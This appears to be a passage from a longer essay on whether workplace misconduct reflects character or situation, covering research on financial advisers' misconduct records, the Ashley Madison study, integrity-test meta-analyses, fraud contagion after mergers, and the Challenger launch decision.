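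However, advisers can offend repeatedly because of their circumstances rather than a lasting disposition. Two advisers in the same office can have very different clients, and the one who sells complicated annuities to retired people has more opportunities to mislead them every year. The risk of another offence also fell with time, from 11% in the year after an offence to about 4% five years later and 1.5% nine years later. A fixed trait would have raised the risk by about the same amount throughout.

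This decline may be partly due to the worst offenders leaving the industry, and the early peak may be partly due to several clients complaining about the same scheme. Temporary troubles could also contribute. Research Live's *Viral actions* mentions research linking personal financial stress to misconduct at work. But even after nine years, the risk was two and a half times the ordinary rate, probably because of something lasting about the advisers or the kind of work they do.

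### Use of a marital-infidelity website

An adviser's misconduct at work could predict later misconduct at work simply because the setting stays the same, or because the adviser has what Doris calls a local trait. These explanations work less well if conduct in private life also predicts conduct at work, where the victims and temptations are different.

Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings*, looked for such a link in data that hackers took from Ashley Madison, a website for married people who want an affair. The data became public in 2015. They used names and credit card billing addresses to find professionals who had paid to use the site. They then compared people who had a record of misconduct, or whom the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had sued, with others of similar age.

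| Group | Paid users in this group | Paid users in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 960 Chicago police officers with serious or repeated complaints | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| 1,319 financial advisers with recent misconduct | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| 613 people the SEC had sued over alleged financial crimes | 4.1% | 2.3% |

The difference for the people the SEC had sued could more easily be due to chance than the other two differences. Police officers with more complaints were also more likely to have used the site, and leaving out complaints about off-duty conduct did not change this result.

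Griffin and colleagues also studied public companies between 2008 and 2014. In an average year, 5.6% of companies either faced a class action lawsuit from investors or corrected their published accounts. If the chief executive or chief financial officer had paid to use the site, the risk was 5.6 percentage points higher, or about double. Neither event proves dishonesty; a company can make an honest mistake in its accounts, for example. But this is a rare test, across many organisations, of whether a leader's character predicts how the organisation behaves.

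A company with a lax culture might attract unfaithful executives and also break rules, without either causing the other. If so, the other top executives at companies in trouble should also have used the site more, but their use was unrelated to these events. Griffin and colleagues conclude that personal and professional conduct are closely related and that ethics is less situational than many people think. They acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out the possibility that unethical companies choose unethical leaders.

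"Closely related" overstates the effect. If an ordinary adviser has a 0.6% chance of offending in a given year, an adviser who paid to use the site has about a 1.3% chance. When free accounts are included, the figures for advisers imply a correlation of about .08 between using the site and misconduct. The correlation could not have exceeded about .24 even if every user had been an offender, because so few men used the site, but .08 is still low.

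The website is also a crude measure of infidelity. Griffin and colleagues cite research suggesting that 20% to 40% of men have an affair at some point, but only 3.9% of the advisers in the comparison group had an account. Men who arrange affairs through a website may take more risks than other unfaithful men. With a better measure, the link between infidelity and misconduct could be stronger or weaker.

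### Executives' own fraud and the fraud they allow

Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015), in *Executives' “off-the-job” behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, studied executives' legal records and their ownership of luxury goods. Chief executives and chief financial officers who had broken the law were more likely to commit fraud at their companies, but those who owned luxury goods were not.

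Davidson and colleagues looked at who had committed each fraud, to separate an executive's own wrongdoing from the culture he or she allows. Chief executives with expensive tastes were no more likely to commit fraud themselves, but fraud by other people in their companies was more likely. These companies were also more likely to make serious unintentional errors in their accounts, which suggests weak controls rather than a dishonest leader.

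While these chief executives were in charge, their companies were also more likely to appoint a chief financial officer with similar tastes, give executives share-based pay that rewarded misreporting, and weaken the board's monitoring. This supports the idea that the chief executive influenced the culture, but a board that already wanted looser controls might have chosen such a person.

Chief executives' ownership of expensive cars or boats was related to fraud by other people at the company, which the chief executive's own honesty did not prevent. Owning such things is not a moral failing, and a character reference would not normally mention it. Someone could correctly believe that the head of a bank or an AI company would never falsify accounts and still be wrong to expect honest accounts from the company.

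### Firms that keep and hire offenders

Misconduct was far more common at some advisory firms than at others. Nearly one in five advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had a misconduct record, compared with fewer than one in a hundred at Goldman Sachs & Co. After adjusting for differences between firms, such as size, Egan and colleagues found about 50% more new misconduct at firms where an owner or executive had a record.

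These gaps may reflect differences in the firms' clients as well as in the honesty of their staff. About one in seven advisers at UBS Financial Services had a misconduct record, but only one in seventy at UBS Securities, which has the same parent company. UBS Financial Services advises individuals, while UBS Securities probably deals mainly with professional investors, who are harder to mislead. Across the industry, misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary households and in counties with more retired people and fewer college graduates.

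Many firms punish misconduct. Within a year of an offence, 48% of offenders had left their firm, compared with 19% of advisers with no offence that year. But 44% of the offenders who left found another job as an adviser within the year, so about 73% of all offenders were still in the industry, at their old firm or a new one.

Those who moved tended to join smaller firms that paid about 10% less and already employed more people with records. Such firms were less likely to get rid of offenders. At firms where a fifth of advisers had a record, a new offence raised an adviser's chance of leaving by only 2 percentage points, compared with 29 points across the industry. These firms may also have a commercial reason to hire offenders. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) cites research showing that much of the money an adviser manages moves with them when they change firms.

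Advisers who change jobs might differ from those who stay, so Egan and colleagues also looked at firms that had closed, where everybody had to find new work. Advisers with recent misconduct were 16 percentage points less likely than their former colleagues to find a new job in the industry and, again, those who did tended to join firms with more offenders.

Because of this sorting, some of the people at a firm with a high rate of misconduct had already offended elsewhere, and the firm tolerates what they do. We cannot tell from its misconduct rate alone how much comes from the people it hired and how much from the way it treats them.

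### Mergers and the spread of misconduct

After regulators expelled the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont, which was known for fraud, many of its advisers joined other firms. Their new colleagues soon began to commit similar frauds. The newcomers may have taught them how, or may have chosen firms where people already thought as they did. William Gerken calls the second explanation "birds of a feather" in the University of Kentucky's *Gatton Prof Finds Financial Fraud Can Be Contagious*.

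*Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015; final version 2018) used mergers to distinguish between these explanations. Suppose one firm buys another, and both have offices in Boston and Chicago. The buyer's Boston office has a history of fraud, but its Chicago office does not. After the merger, the two firms' offices in each city combine. All the acquired firm's advisers now have a new employer, but only those in Boston have new colleagues with a history of fraud.

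If the Boston advisers then commit more fraud than the Chicago advisers from the same old firm, like-minded hiring is a poor explanation, because the same firm had hired both groups and neither had chosen its new colleagues. Firm-wide changes are also a poor explanation, because they would affect both cities. For example, Yimfor and Tookes point out in *Misconduct Synergies from Mergers* that a merger can reduce wrongdoing if it improves monitoring, but firm-wide monitoring would improve in both Boston and Chicago.

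Dimmock and colleagues studied 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011. They counted customer complaints as fraud unless the customer withdrew them or an arbitration panel dismissed them, so their figures include some negligence. Advisers were 38% more likely to commit fraud in the three years after a merger if their new colleagues had an above-average rate of past fraud. The comparison controlled for the advisers' own records and those of their old colleagues.

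To check whether the result was a coincidence, they randomly reassigned advisers to offices within their merged firms 5,000 times. None of these reassignments produced an effect even half as large as the real one. The result also held when they compared offices of the same firm in the same county. It held when they left out supervisors too, which makes a lax boss in the new office a less likely explanation. The effect seemed stronger between colleagues of similar age or the same ethnicity, but the evidence for this was weaker.

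The method still assumes that firms did not combine offices for reasons connected with fraud. If managers closed well-run offices and sent their staff to badly run ones with more demanding sales targets, for example, the targets could explain some of the effect. But the study is much better evidence that colleagues influence each other than a comparison of misconduct rates at different firms.

The influence on any one adviser is modest. An adviser with no recorded fraud in the three years before a merger had a 1.65% chance of one in the three years after, and a 38% increase would raise this to about 2.3%. Advisers with a recorded fraud before the merger had a 15.19% chance of another. An adviser's own record was therefore a much better guide to later fraud than their new colleagues' records, although it reflects both the adviser's character and everything that stayed the same in their work.

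Good conduct may not spread as easily as misconduct. Dimmock and Gerken write in *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team*, published by the American Association for Physician Leadership, that honest employees rarely lead dishonest colleagues to make better choices. If that is right, a firm that hires a few offenders cannot rely on its honest majority to reform them.

### Bad records and clean records

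A bad record raises the expected risk of misconduct much more than a clean record lowers it. In the merger study, 1.14% of advisers had committed fraud in the three years before the merger. At that rate, 114 out of 10,000 advisers would have a record, and about 17 of them would commit fraud again within three years after the merger. About 163 of the 9,886 advisers with clean records would also commit fraud in that period, so about nine in ten offenders would have had clean records.

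An adviser whose record is unknown has an estimated 1.80% risk of misconduct. A bad record raises that estimate to 15.19%, more than eight times as high, while a clean one lowers it only to 1.65%. The infidelity data have the same pattern. Of the advisers with recent misconduct, 92.6% had no account on the website, compared with 96.1% of those without misconduct. Having an account therefore nearly doubles the estimated odds of misconduct, while not having one reduces them by only about 4%.

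This asymmetry would arise even if honest and dishonest people were equally consistent, so it does not mean that vice is more stable than virtue. It arises because recorded offences are so rare that nearly everybody has a clean record, including most people who will offend later. A clean record therefore does little to distinguish one adviser from another.

A longer record helps but does not remove the problem. In Griffin and colleagues' data, about 58% of the advisers who offended in 2015 or 2016 had no earlier misconduct. Some people with clean records have also done wrong undetected, and Egan and colleagues note that some advisers may have had damaging entries removed. Others have had little opportunity to do wrong. For example, a trader who moves from dealing with professional investors to advising retired people may have a clean record mainly because the old job offered few chances to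 cheat.

A record of fraud is a weak basis for calling any one adviser dishonest. About 85% of the advisers who had committed fraud before a merger had no recorded fraud in the three years after it. Some may have been careless rather than dishonest, some may have worked in an office that encouraged what they did, and others may have changed. A customer choosing someone to manage a pension can still reasonably avoid all of them, because a ninefold difference in risk is large and another adviser is easy to find.

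An employer who refused to hire any of the 114 advisers with a record would avoid only about 17 of the 180 later offenders, though this might also protect colleagues from bad influence. The other 9,886 advisers have no record, so the employer would need another way to tell them apart, such as a questionnaire for applicants.

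## Integrity tests and pooled studies of misconduct at work

An integrity test is a questionnaire that employers give to job applicants to predict theft, dishonesty and other misconduct. It does not rely on applicants having been caught before, so it could help distinguish between applicants with equally clean records.

*Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992) describes two kinds of test. Overt tests ask applicants directly what they think about dishonest behaviour, and some also ask about their own past dishonesty. Personality-based tests, whose purpose is hidden from applicants, measure traits such as reliability, sociability and trustworthiness, and aim to predict many kinds of trouble, from lateness and drug abuse to violence. Publishers gave these traits many names, including moral reasoning, hostility and energy level, but Ones and colleagues thought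 the tests might all measure conscientiousness.

Applicants can easily guess which answers to an overt test look best, and the test would be useless if everybody gave those answers. But it can still be useful if dishonest people answer differently from honest ones on average. Some people who steal may think that everyone does and see no harm in saying so.

### How well the tests predict

Researchers measure a test's validity by correlating people's scores with their conduct or performance at work. In a predictive study, they test applicants and check on them later. In a concurrent study, they test current employees and compare the scores with conduct that has mostly already happened. Ones and colleagues found that concurrent studies may exaggerate how well the tests predict misconduct among applicants. Employees have less reason than applicants to fake their answers, and someone who has been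 stealing for a year may have come to think of theft as normal.

*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones and colleagues, 1993) pooled 665 correlations based on more than 576,000 data points. It estimated a correlation of .41 between test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance. The tests also predicted misconduct in a wide range of settings. In studies that tested applicants and did not rely on them to report their own later misconduct, scores predicted disruptive behaviour, broadly defined, better than they predicted theft alone. Epstein's point about averaging may explain this, since a measure that combines absences, broken rules and disciplinary problems covers many acts, while a recorded theft may be a single one.

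Other researchers worried that this literature relied heavily on unpublished data from the companies that sell the tests. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) therefore included only studies that met professional standards for validating a test. Across the 104 studies, test scores had average correlations of .26 with misconduct, .13 with performance in training, .12 with job performance and .07 with leaving the job.

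Statistical corrections raise these figures slightly. If a supervisor would rate the same employee differently next month, part of the rating is noise, which lowers its correlation with anything else. Correcting for this raised the correlation with misconduct to .32 and with job performance to .15. Employers also tend to hire high scorers, which lowers the correlation among the people they hire. An illustrative correction for this raised the job performance figure from .15 to .18, still less than half of .41.

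Studies by test publishers gave a corrected correlation of .27 between integrity test scores and job performance, compared with .12 in studies by other researchers. The gap could reflect publishers' interest in high figures, but the two groups may also have studied different tests and employers. Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012) objected in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* that the new analysis used only part of the available data and included scales that were not integrity tests. Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012) argued in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* that the analysis reached cautious conclusions because its scope was limited. Van Iddekinge's team replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the studies they could obtain from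 the 1993 analysis met their standards.

Both sides accept that the tests predict misconduct to some extent, but how well they appear to predict it depends on how the misconduct is measured. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a corrected correlation of .42 when employees reported their own misconduct, but only .15 with employers' records and .11 with reports from other people.

The high figure may partly reflect candour, because people who admit on a test that they tolerate theft may also be more willing to admit stealing. But the low figures may be too low, because employers miss most theft. If 10% of employees steal and the employer catches one in seven of them at random, a true correlation of .42 between test scores and stealing would appear in the employer's records as about .15. The real figure is probably between the high and low figures, but these data don't narrow it down much.

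More recent work has lowered the estimates for job performance again. Master-HR's summary for employers, *New study providing updated validity estimates*, reports that Paul Sackett and colleagues re-examined earlier pooled studies in 2021 and found that many had substantially overestimated the validity of selection methods. Their revision concerned job performance, so it does not settle how well integrity tests predict misconduct.

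### A thousand applicants

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 applicants take a test of roughly this quality, and that 50 of them (5%) would commit an offence if hired. The test flags 70% of those 50 and 30% of the other 950, which makes 35 people who would offend and 285 who would not. About 11% of the 320 people flagged would offend, compared with 2.2% (15 people) of the 680 who pass. The correlation between being flagged and offending is .19, slightly higher than the .15 that Van Iddekinge and colleagues found with employers' records.

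An employer who needs 680 people would hire about 34 offenders by choosing at random, but only 15 by using the test. The employer may well think this reduction is worth the cost of the questionnaire. Applicants have more reason to object, because the test rejects about eight innocent people for every offender.

The test is also a poor guarantee for the workforce as a whole. If the employer hires 100 people who passed, the chance that at least one will offend is 1 - (1 - 0.022)^100, or about 89%. Without the test it would be over 99%. Screening therefore does little to prevent a disaster that any one dishonest employee could cause. It is much more useful against losses that add up across employees, such as theft from a chain of shops, where cutting the number of thieves by more than half could save a lot of money.

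Some evidence does concern whole organisations, such as a fall in stock losses after an employer introduces a test. Ones and colleagues did not find such falls convincing on their own. A shop worried enough about theft to start testing applicants may also install cameras or count its stock more carefully.

### Thirty years of research on unethical choices

An integrity test assesses the applicant but not the job. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) covers both, pooling more than thirty years of research on unethical choices at work. Its "apples" are individuals, its "cases" are the moral issues they face and its "barrels" are organisations. According to *Rotten Apples, Bad Barrels and Sticky Situations* (Barends, Capezio and colleagues, 2019), the pooled research covered 43,914 people, both employees and university students. The 2019 paper lists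 these correlations from the 2010 study.

| Possible cause | Group | Correlation with unethical choice |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | Individual | .27 |
| Belief that outside forces control what happens | Individual | .13 |
| More advanced moral reasoning | Individual | -.16 |
| Agreement among other people that the act is wrong | Issue | -.34 |
| Climate of self-interest | Organisation | .14 |
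| Climate of concern for others | Organisation | -.29 |
| Climate of following rules | Organisation | -.31 |

The strongest correlations for issues and organisations are slightly larger than the strongest for individuals, but this is weak support for situationism. Studies usually measure an organisation's climate by asking its employees, and someone who cheats on expenses has a reason to say that everyone there looks after themselves. Part of the correlation with climate may also come from who joins, if Machiavellian people prefer to work where nobody worries much about rules, as the dishonest Danish students preferred careers outside public service.

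Having a code of conduct was almost unrelated to unethical choices, with a correlation of .07 in magnitude. Enforcing the code was linked to fewer unethical choices, with a correlation of about -.41. Outsiders can usually read a company's code but cannot see whether its managers enforce it.

Some of the pooled studies measured intentions and others measured acts. Several causes predicted acts better than they predicted intentions, so an average that mixes the two probably understates how well those causes predict acts. Kish-Gephart and colleagues had not expected this difference. They suggest that researchers, who have mostly treated unethical choices as calculated, should pay more attention to impulse. Another possible reason for the difference is that stated intentions vary too little for traits to predict them. In the Amsterdam experiment, for example, hardly any of the students who only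 imagined the situation said they would obey.

Experiments show more clearly what causes misconduct. Barends and colleagues describe a 2017 analysis by Belle and Cantarelli that pooled 137 experiments, mostly with students. Monitoring people reduced unethical behaviour by 0.84 standard deviations, which corresponds to a correlation of about -.39 if the groups compared are equal in size. Social influences, such as seeing other people cheat, increased it by 0.48 standard deviations. Wanting to see oneself as honest reduced it by 0.56. This last result is some evidence that character matters, although a wish to feel honest during an experiment may not last through a career.

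The screening example shows how a change in the setting can outweigh careful hiring. Suppose the employer introduces harsh sales targets that raise the share of applicants who would offend from 5% to 20%, while the test stays as accurate as before. Of the 1,000 applicants, 620 would now pass, and 60 of those, or 9.7%, would offend. That is about half the rate without the test, but nearly twice the 5% the employer would have had with the old targets and no test.

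### Leaders and disloyal employees

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Bad Apples or Bad Leaders?* describes a pooled analysis of 235 studies of workplace deviance, with 66,990 respondents. Deviance here means behaviour that breaks an organisation's norms and threatens the organisation or its employees, such as stealing property or lashing out at a colleague. According to the article, people low in conscientiousness and agreeableness are more prone to deviance, but research on personality ignores what leaders do. The article concludes that leaders strongly affect whether their employees misbehave.

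Other pooled studies have similar results. Barends and colleagues cite one, covering 54,920 employees, in which perceptions of ethical leadership correlated at .61 with employees' ethical behaviour. This is suspiciously high. An employee who steals may justify it by describing the boss as unfair, and one who likes the boss may give flattering answers about both the boss and themselves. Employees' behaviour can also affect how managers lead, because a manager who keeps catching people stealing may become harsh and distrustful.

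Deviance also measures conduct from the employer's point of view. In the MIT Sloan article, it includes leaking confidential information, so an engineer who reveals proof of fraud could count as more deviant than colleagues who keep quiet. Barends and colleagues note that some researchers prefer to separate deviance from unethical behaviour because breaking an organisation's norms does not necessarily mean breaking society's.

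Counterproductive work behaviour is conduct by employees that harms the organisation or its people, such as theft, sabotage or fraud against it. Unethical pro-organisational behaviour is wrongdoing meant to benefit one's employer rather than oneself, such as fixing prices with competitors, falsifying accounts or hiding a product's faults from customers. Motives are often mixed. For example, a financial adviser who sells a pensioner an unsuitable annuity may earn a personal commission as well as a fee for the firm.

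Researchers have mostly judged integrity tests by how well they predict wrongdoing against the employer. Ones and colleagues list theft, absence, lateness, violence, drug use, damage to property and breaking the organisation's rules among the outcomes used. Employers have good reason to record these, but much less reason to record lies that staff tell customers on their behalf. A supervisor who cares only about sales may even give the best performance ratings to someone who misleads customers. A company could therefore have staff who score well on integrity tests and rarely steal from it, but who cheat outsiders. Customer complaints, which Egan and colleagues used to study financial advisers, would be a better test of honesty towards outsiders.

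### Wrongdoing for the employer

*The Effect of Unethical Leadership on Employees' Unethical Pro-Organizational Behaviour* (Harun and Taib, 2026) pooled 20 results from 12 studies with 6,892 participants, mostly in China and the United States. Some studies measured abusive or authoritarian leadership, and others measured whether leaders themselves broke rules for the company or made excuses for doing so. The average correlation between such leadership and employees' wrongdoing for the company was .275, almost exactly the correlation between Machiavellianism and unethical choice in the 2010 analysis.

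The results behind this average varied widely, however. About 92% of the variation between them was not due to chance, and a new study could plausibly find anything from no relationship to a correlation above .5. The average would have been about .23 if Harun and Taib had not removed one outlying result. They also included only published studies and found signs that small studies with weak results were missing, although a second check gave no reason to lower the estimate. Some of the studies were experiments in which people read about an imaginary leader. Such experiments give clearer evidence of what influences what, but they do not show what employees do at work.

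One of the studies, from a Chinese financial company, found that the leader's effect depended on the follower. When leaders broke rules for the company, Machiavellian subordinates copied them, while those low in the trait were more likely to do helpful work beyond their duties. This is a clear example of interactionism, and it is encouraging for employers who select for character because not every subordinate followed the leader's bad example.

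Loyalty looks much less reliable as a protection. Harun and Taib cite research in which employees who identified strongly with their organisation were more likely to do wrong for it, because they could see the act as necessary for its success. Haslam and Reicher's idea of engaged followership would predict this. Caring about a company gives people a good reason not to steal from it, but also a reason to hide its mistakes. Barends and colleagues describe a related result, in which people who risked exclusion from their work group were more likely to do wrong for the organisation, but only if belonging mattered to them.

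Contentment may work in a similar way. According to the conference paper *The who, when, and where of unethical choices*, people who are more satisfied with their jobs are less likely to plan and make unethical choices. But Barends and colleagues describe an experiment with 63 middle managers in which the happier ones were more likely to give in when a superior pressed them to do something unethical. One small experiment is weak evidence, but it suggests that high scores on a staff satisfaction survey, which many people would take as a sign of a healthy company, could go with less resistance to bad instructions.

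Whether conscientiousness has the same weakness is less clear. Conscientious employees are less likely to steal or miss work, and the personality-based integrity tests may work mainly by identifying them. In the French game show, conscientious contestants gave stronger shocks, but the small American study suggested the opposite. A conscientious engineer whose manager wants a misleading safety report could feel bound by the deadline or by the safety rules, and an employer cannot predict which from a general score for dutifulness.

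Barends and colleagues describe two studies in which people high in authoritarianism were more likely than others to resist a supervisor's unethical request, the reverse of what Bocchiaro and Zimbardo found in Palermo. Barends and colleagues point out that such people also care a lot about laws and regulations, which may explain the difference. An employee whose boss asks for something illegal has to choose between the boss and the law, while the students in Palermo faced a scientist and perhaps had no particular rule in mind. If this explanation is right, dutiful employees will protect the public best where the law is clear and they know it. They will be less help in a new industry, where no rule yet forbids what the boss is asking them to do.

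## The Challenger launch decision

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger in the cold forecast for the next morning. No launch rule set a minimum temperature for the part that worried them. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

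There are two main accounts of this decision. In one, managers knew of a serious danger and risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule, so more scrupulous managers would probably have prevented the accident. In the other, the managers followed NASA's procedures and sincerely believed the risk was acceptable, so more scrupulous managers might well have made the same decision.

### The joint and its seals

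Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between segments against hot gas, and the second ring was a backup for the first. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, concluded that the seals in the lowest of these joints on the right booster had failed.

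NASA had known of a weakness in the booster joints since 1977, when a test showed that pressure inside the rocket forced the two sides of a joint apart instead of pressing them together, as Thiokol's designers had expected. If the gap opened far enough, the backup ring could lose contact with the metal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign, one of which warned of catastrophic failure. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo.

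In December 1982 Marshall formally accepted that the crew could not count on the second ring. NASA rules required a backup, so headquarters approved a waiver three months later. Several managers still believed the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

### How damage became acceptable

The sociologist Diane Vaughan drew on this history for her idea of normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as normal because earlier ones did not lead to disaster. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) describes a cycle that NASA and Thiokol repeated for years. Engineers found damage they had not predicted and treated it as a new risk, then analysed it and found technical reasons to consider it tolerable. The shuttle flew again and returned safely, and the limit of acceptable damage was now wider.

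The designers had expected no hot gas to touch the rings at all. The Rogers Commission traced what happened instead.

| Flight | Damage to the rings | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas burned 0.053 inches into a first ring | The top-level review before the next flight did not discuss it |
| February 1984 | Gas burned up to 0.050 inches into a first ring between segments | Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away 0.090 inches at most, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in a laboratory |
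| January 1985 | Gas got past first rings in both boosters, and a second ring showed heat damage | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" |
| April 1985 | Gas burned 0.171 inches into a first ring at the nozzle and 0.032 inches into the second | Marshall blamed a weak leak test and raised the test pressure |

The margin that justified flying after February 1984 was about 5%, the difference between 0.090 and 0.095 inches. Fourteen months later, gas burned away nearly twice the supposed maximum from a first ring that had never sealed. The calculation had assumed that it would.

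Raising the test pressure also caused problems, because the leak test blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and the holes let jets of gas through. Engineers had found damage in the joints between segments on only one of the first nine flights. After Marshall raised the test pressure for those joints in 1984, they found it on more than half. Both organisations knew that the test could cause damage but wanted to be sure that the rings sealed.

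After the April 1985 flight, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which required the problem to be resolved or justified before each flight. He then waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last launch.

Each decision built on the previous one, so nobody ever had to choose between a shuttle with undamaged seals and the one they were flying by 1986. Vaughan adds that most launches had no booster damage and that the incidents looked random, which made the warnings seem weak. This explanation fits the early years better than 1985, when inspectors found signs of heat or escaping gas on the seals after eight of the nine flights. By then, people had become used to the warnings.

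The safe landings were also weaker evidence than they seemed. If every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be 0.96^24, or about 38%. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot does not make the next one safer.

Some engineers did object. On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, warned Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, that a failure like the one in April could happen in a joint between segments and kill the crew. Thiokol set up a task force the next month. In October Robert Ebeling, a manager whose staff worked on the seals, began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that others in the company were delaying the task force by every possible means.

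### The management hat

When Ebeling heard the forecast on 27 January, he called the engineers together, then telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida. McDonald told him that the launch temperature should be an engineering decision, not a management one.

That evening a conference call connected Thiokol's plant in Utah with NASA staff at Marshall and in Florida. According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, Boisjoly argued that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. He later compared sealing the joint with a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In Thiokol's tests the previous year, a ring at 100°F had stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Lund recommended waiting until the rings were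 at 53°F or warmer, the lowest ring temperature on any previous shuttle flight.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. He later accepted that he might have asked whether he should wait until April. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, at first said he could not recommend launching. He then asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, but the discussion lasted half an hour.

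About ten engineers and four managers took part in this private discussion. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against launching. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad, and Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot that gas had left on earlier flights. Both gave up when they thought nobody was listening. Mason then asked Lund to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat". Lund joined the other three managers in recommending the launch. Back on the conference call, Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

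Hardy would not launch over the contractor's objection, so Thiokol had a veto. The outcome depended on whose refusal counted, rather than on how many refusals were needed to stop the act, as in the committee example at the start. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching, but calling the choice a management decision reduced the number of people making it from about fourteen to four.

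Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its rockets were ready to fly. That night he tried to prove that the rocket would fail, and he could not. He realised only days later that the burden of proof had been reversed. When evidence is inconclusive, the decision can depend entirely on which side has to prove its case, so even an honest person can reach the wrong answer by accepting the wrong burden.

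However, Lund may have changed his mind partly because of the evidence, not only because he was asked to think like a manager. Between his two answers, he had also heard Mulloy's technical arguments, and in the private discussion the managers recalled tests in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it. But those tests took place at ordinary temperatures, so they did not answer the engineers' concern about cold rubber.

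### Mistake or misconduct

Vaughan expected to find misconduct when she began her research. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025), she recalls that the Rogers Commission's report made the managers look amoral and calculating. After studying the original records, she concluded that the Commission had not understood the language NASA's managers used or how they made decisions. In her view, the actions it had called violations conformed to NASA's rules, and the disaster resulted from "mistake, not misconduct".

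Mulloy testified that he did not tell Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, about the argument with Thiokol. No launch rule covered the temperature of the joint, so he thought nobody had broken one and his own level of management had settled the matter. Aldrich told the Rogers Commission that the rules required managers to report critical problems to him, but he thought Marshall's staff had not considered this one serious enough. A reporting rule like this gives little protection once the people applying it have come to see a danger as normal.

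Several facts support Vaughan, starting with the engineers' own part in getting the damage accepted. Boisjoly's main chart that night came from an earlier presentation, and he said it set out the reasons for continuing to fly. McDonald argued for a delay even after Thiokol had reversed its position, and according to the Online Ethics Center he later alerted the Rogers Commission to the conference call. Yet seven weeks before the launch, he had asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, while noting that a full solution was some way off. His colleague Brian Russell testified that he drafted the request because someone had asked him to. If people this worried about the seals could treat the problem as routine paperwork, it is easier to believe that less worried managers sincerely thought the risk acceptable.

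The evidence also looked weaker that night than it was. NASA's staff pointed out that gas had leaked past a ring after a launch at 75°F as well as at 53°F, and Boisjoly could not quantify the danger. NASA officials later said the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* (1986). But the managers had compared only the flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern. The Rogers Commission found damage in the joints between segments on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. Neither organisation had made this comparison, even though it would have helped the engineers' case, which points to poor analysis more than to concealment.

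The rival account also has good evidence. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Rogers Commission believed that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous. The Commission found that Thiokol's management had reversed its position "in order to accommodate a major customer". Six months earlier, Boisjoly had warned that NASA might give the contract to a competitor if Thiokol didn't solve the seal problem. He testified that management was under a lot of pressure, and that the engineers had to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that launching was unsafe. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had much effect on him. He had an obvious reason to say so, but Boisjoly was describing the motives of people who had just overruled him.

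Information also repeatedly failed to reach senior managers. In February 1985 an 18-page briefing on the rings, which warned about cold, was cut to a single chart that did not mention temperature. On the night before the launch, neither Aldrich nor the launch director, Gene Thomas, heard about the engineers' objection. Thomas later said that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. NASA required managers to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, and the Rogers Commission found that Marshall had apparently not done so. This is hard to reconcile with Vaughan's claim that the managers broke no rules, even if they misunderstood the requirement.

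It is much less clear that anyone expected the seals to fail. Earlier that day, Thiokol's staff had thought that waiting until noon or the afternoon might be enough. A manager who foresaw the loss of a shuttle would have gained little by refusing to wait a few hours, though a permanent limit of 53°F could have caused much longer delays in winter. Hardy also refused to overrule the contractor, and Reinartz asked for objections, so it seems more likely that they thought the question was open than that they were hiding a known danger.

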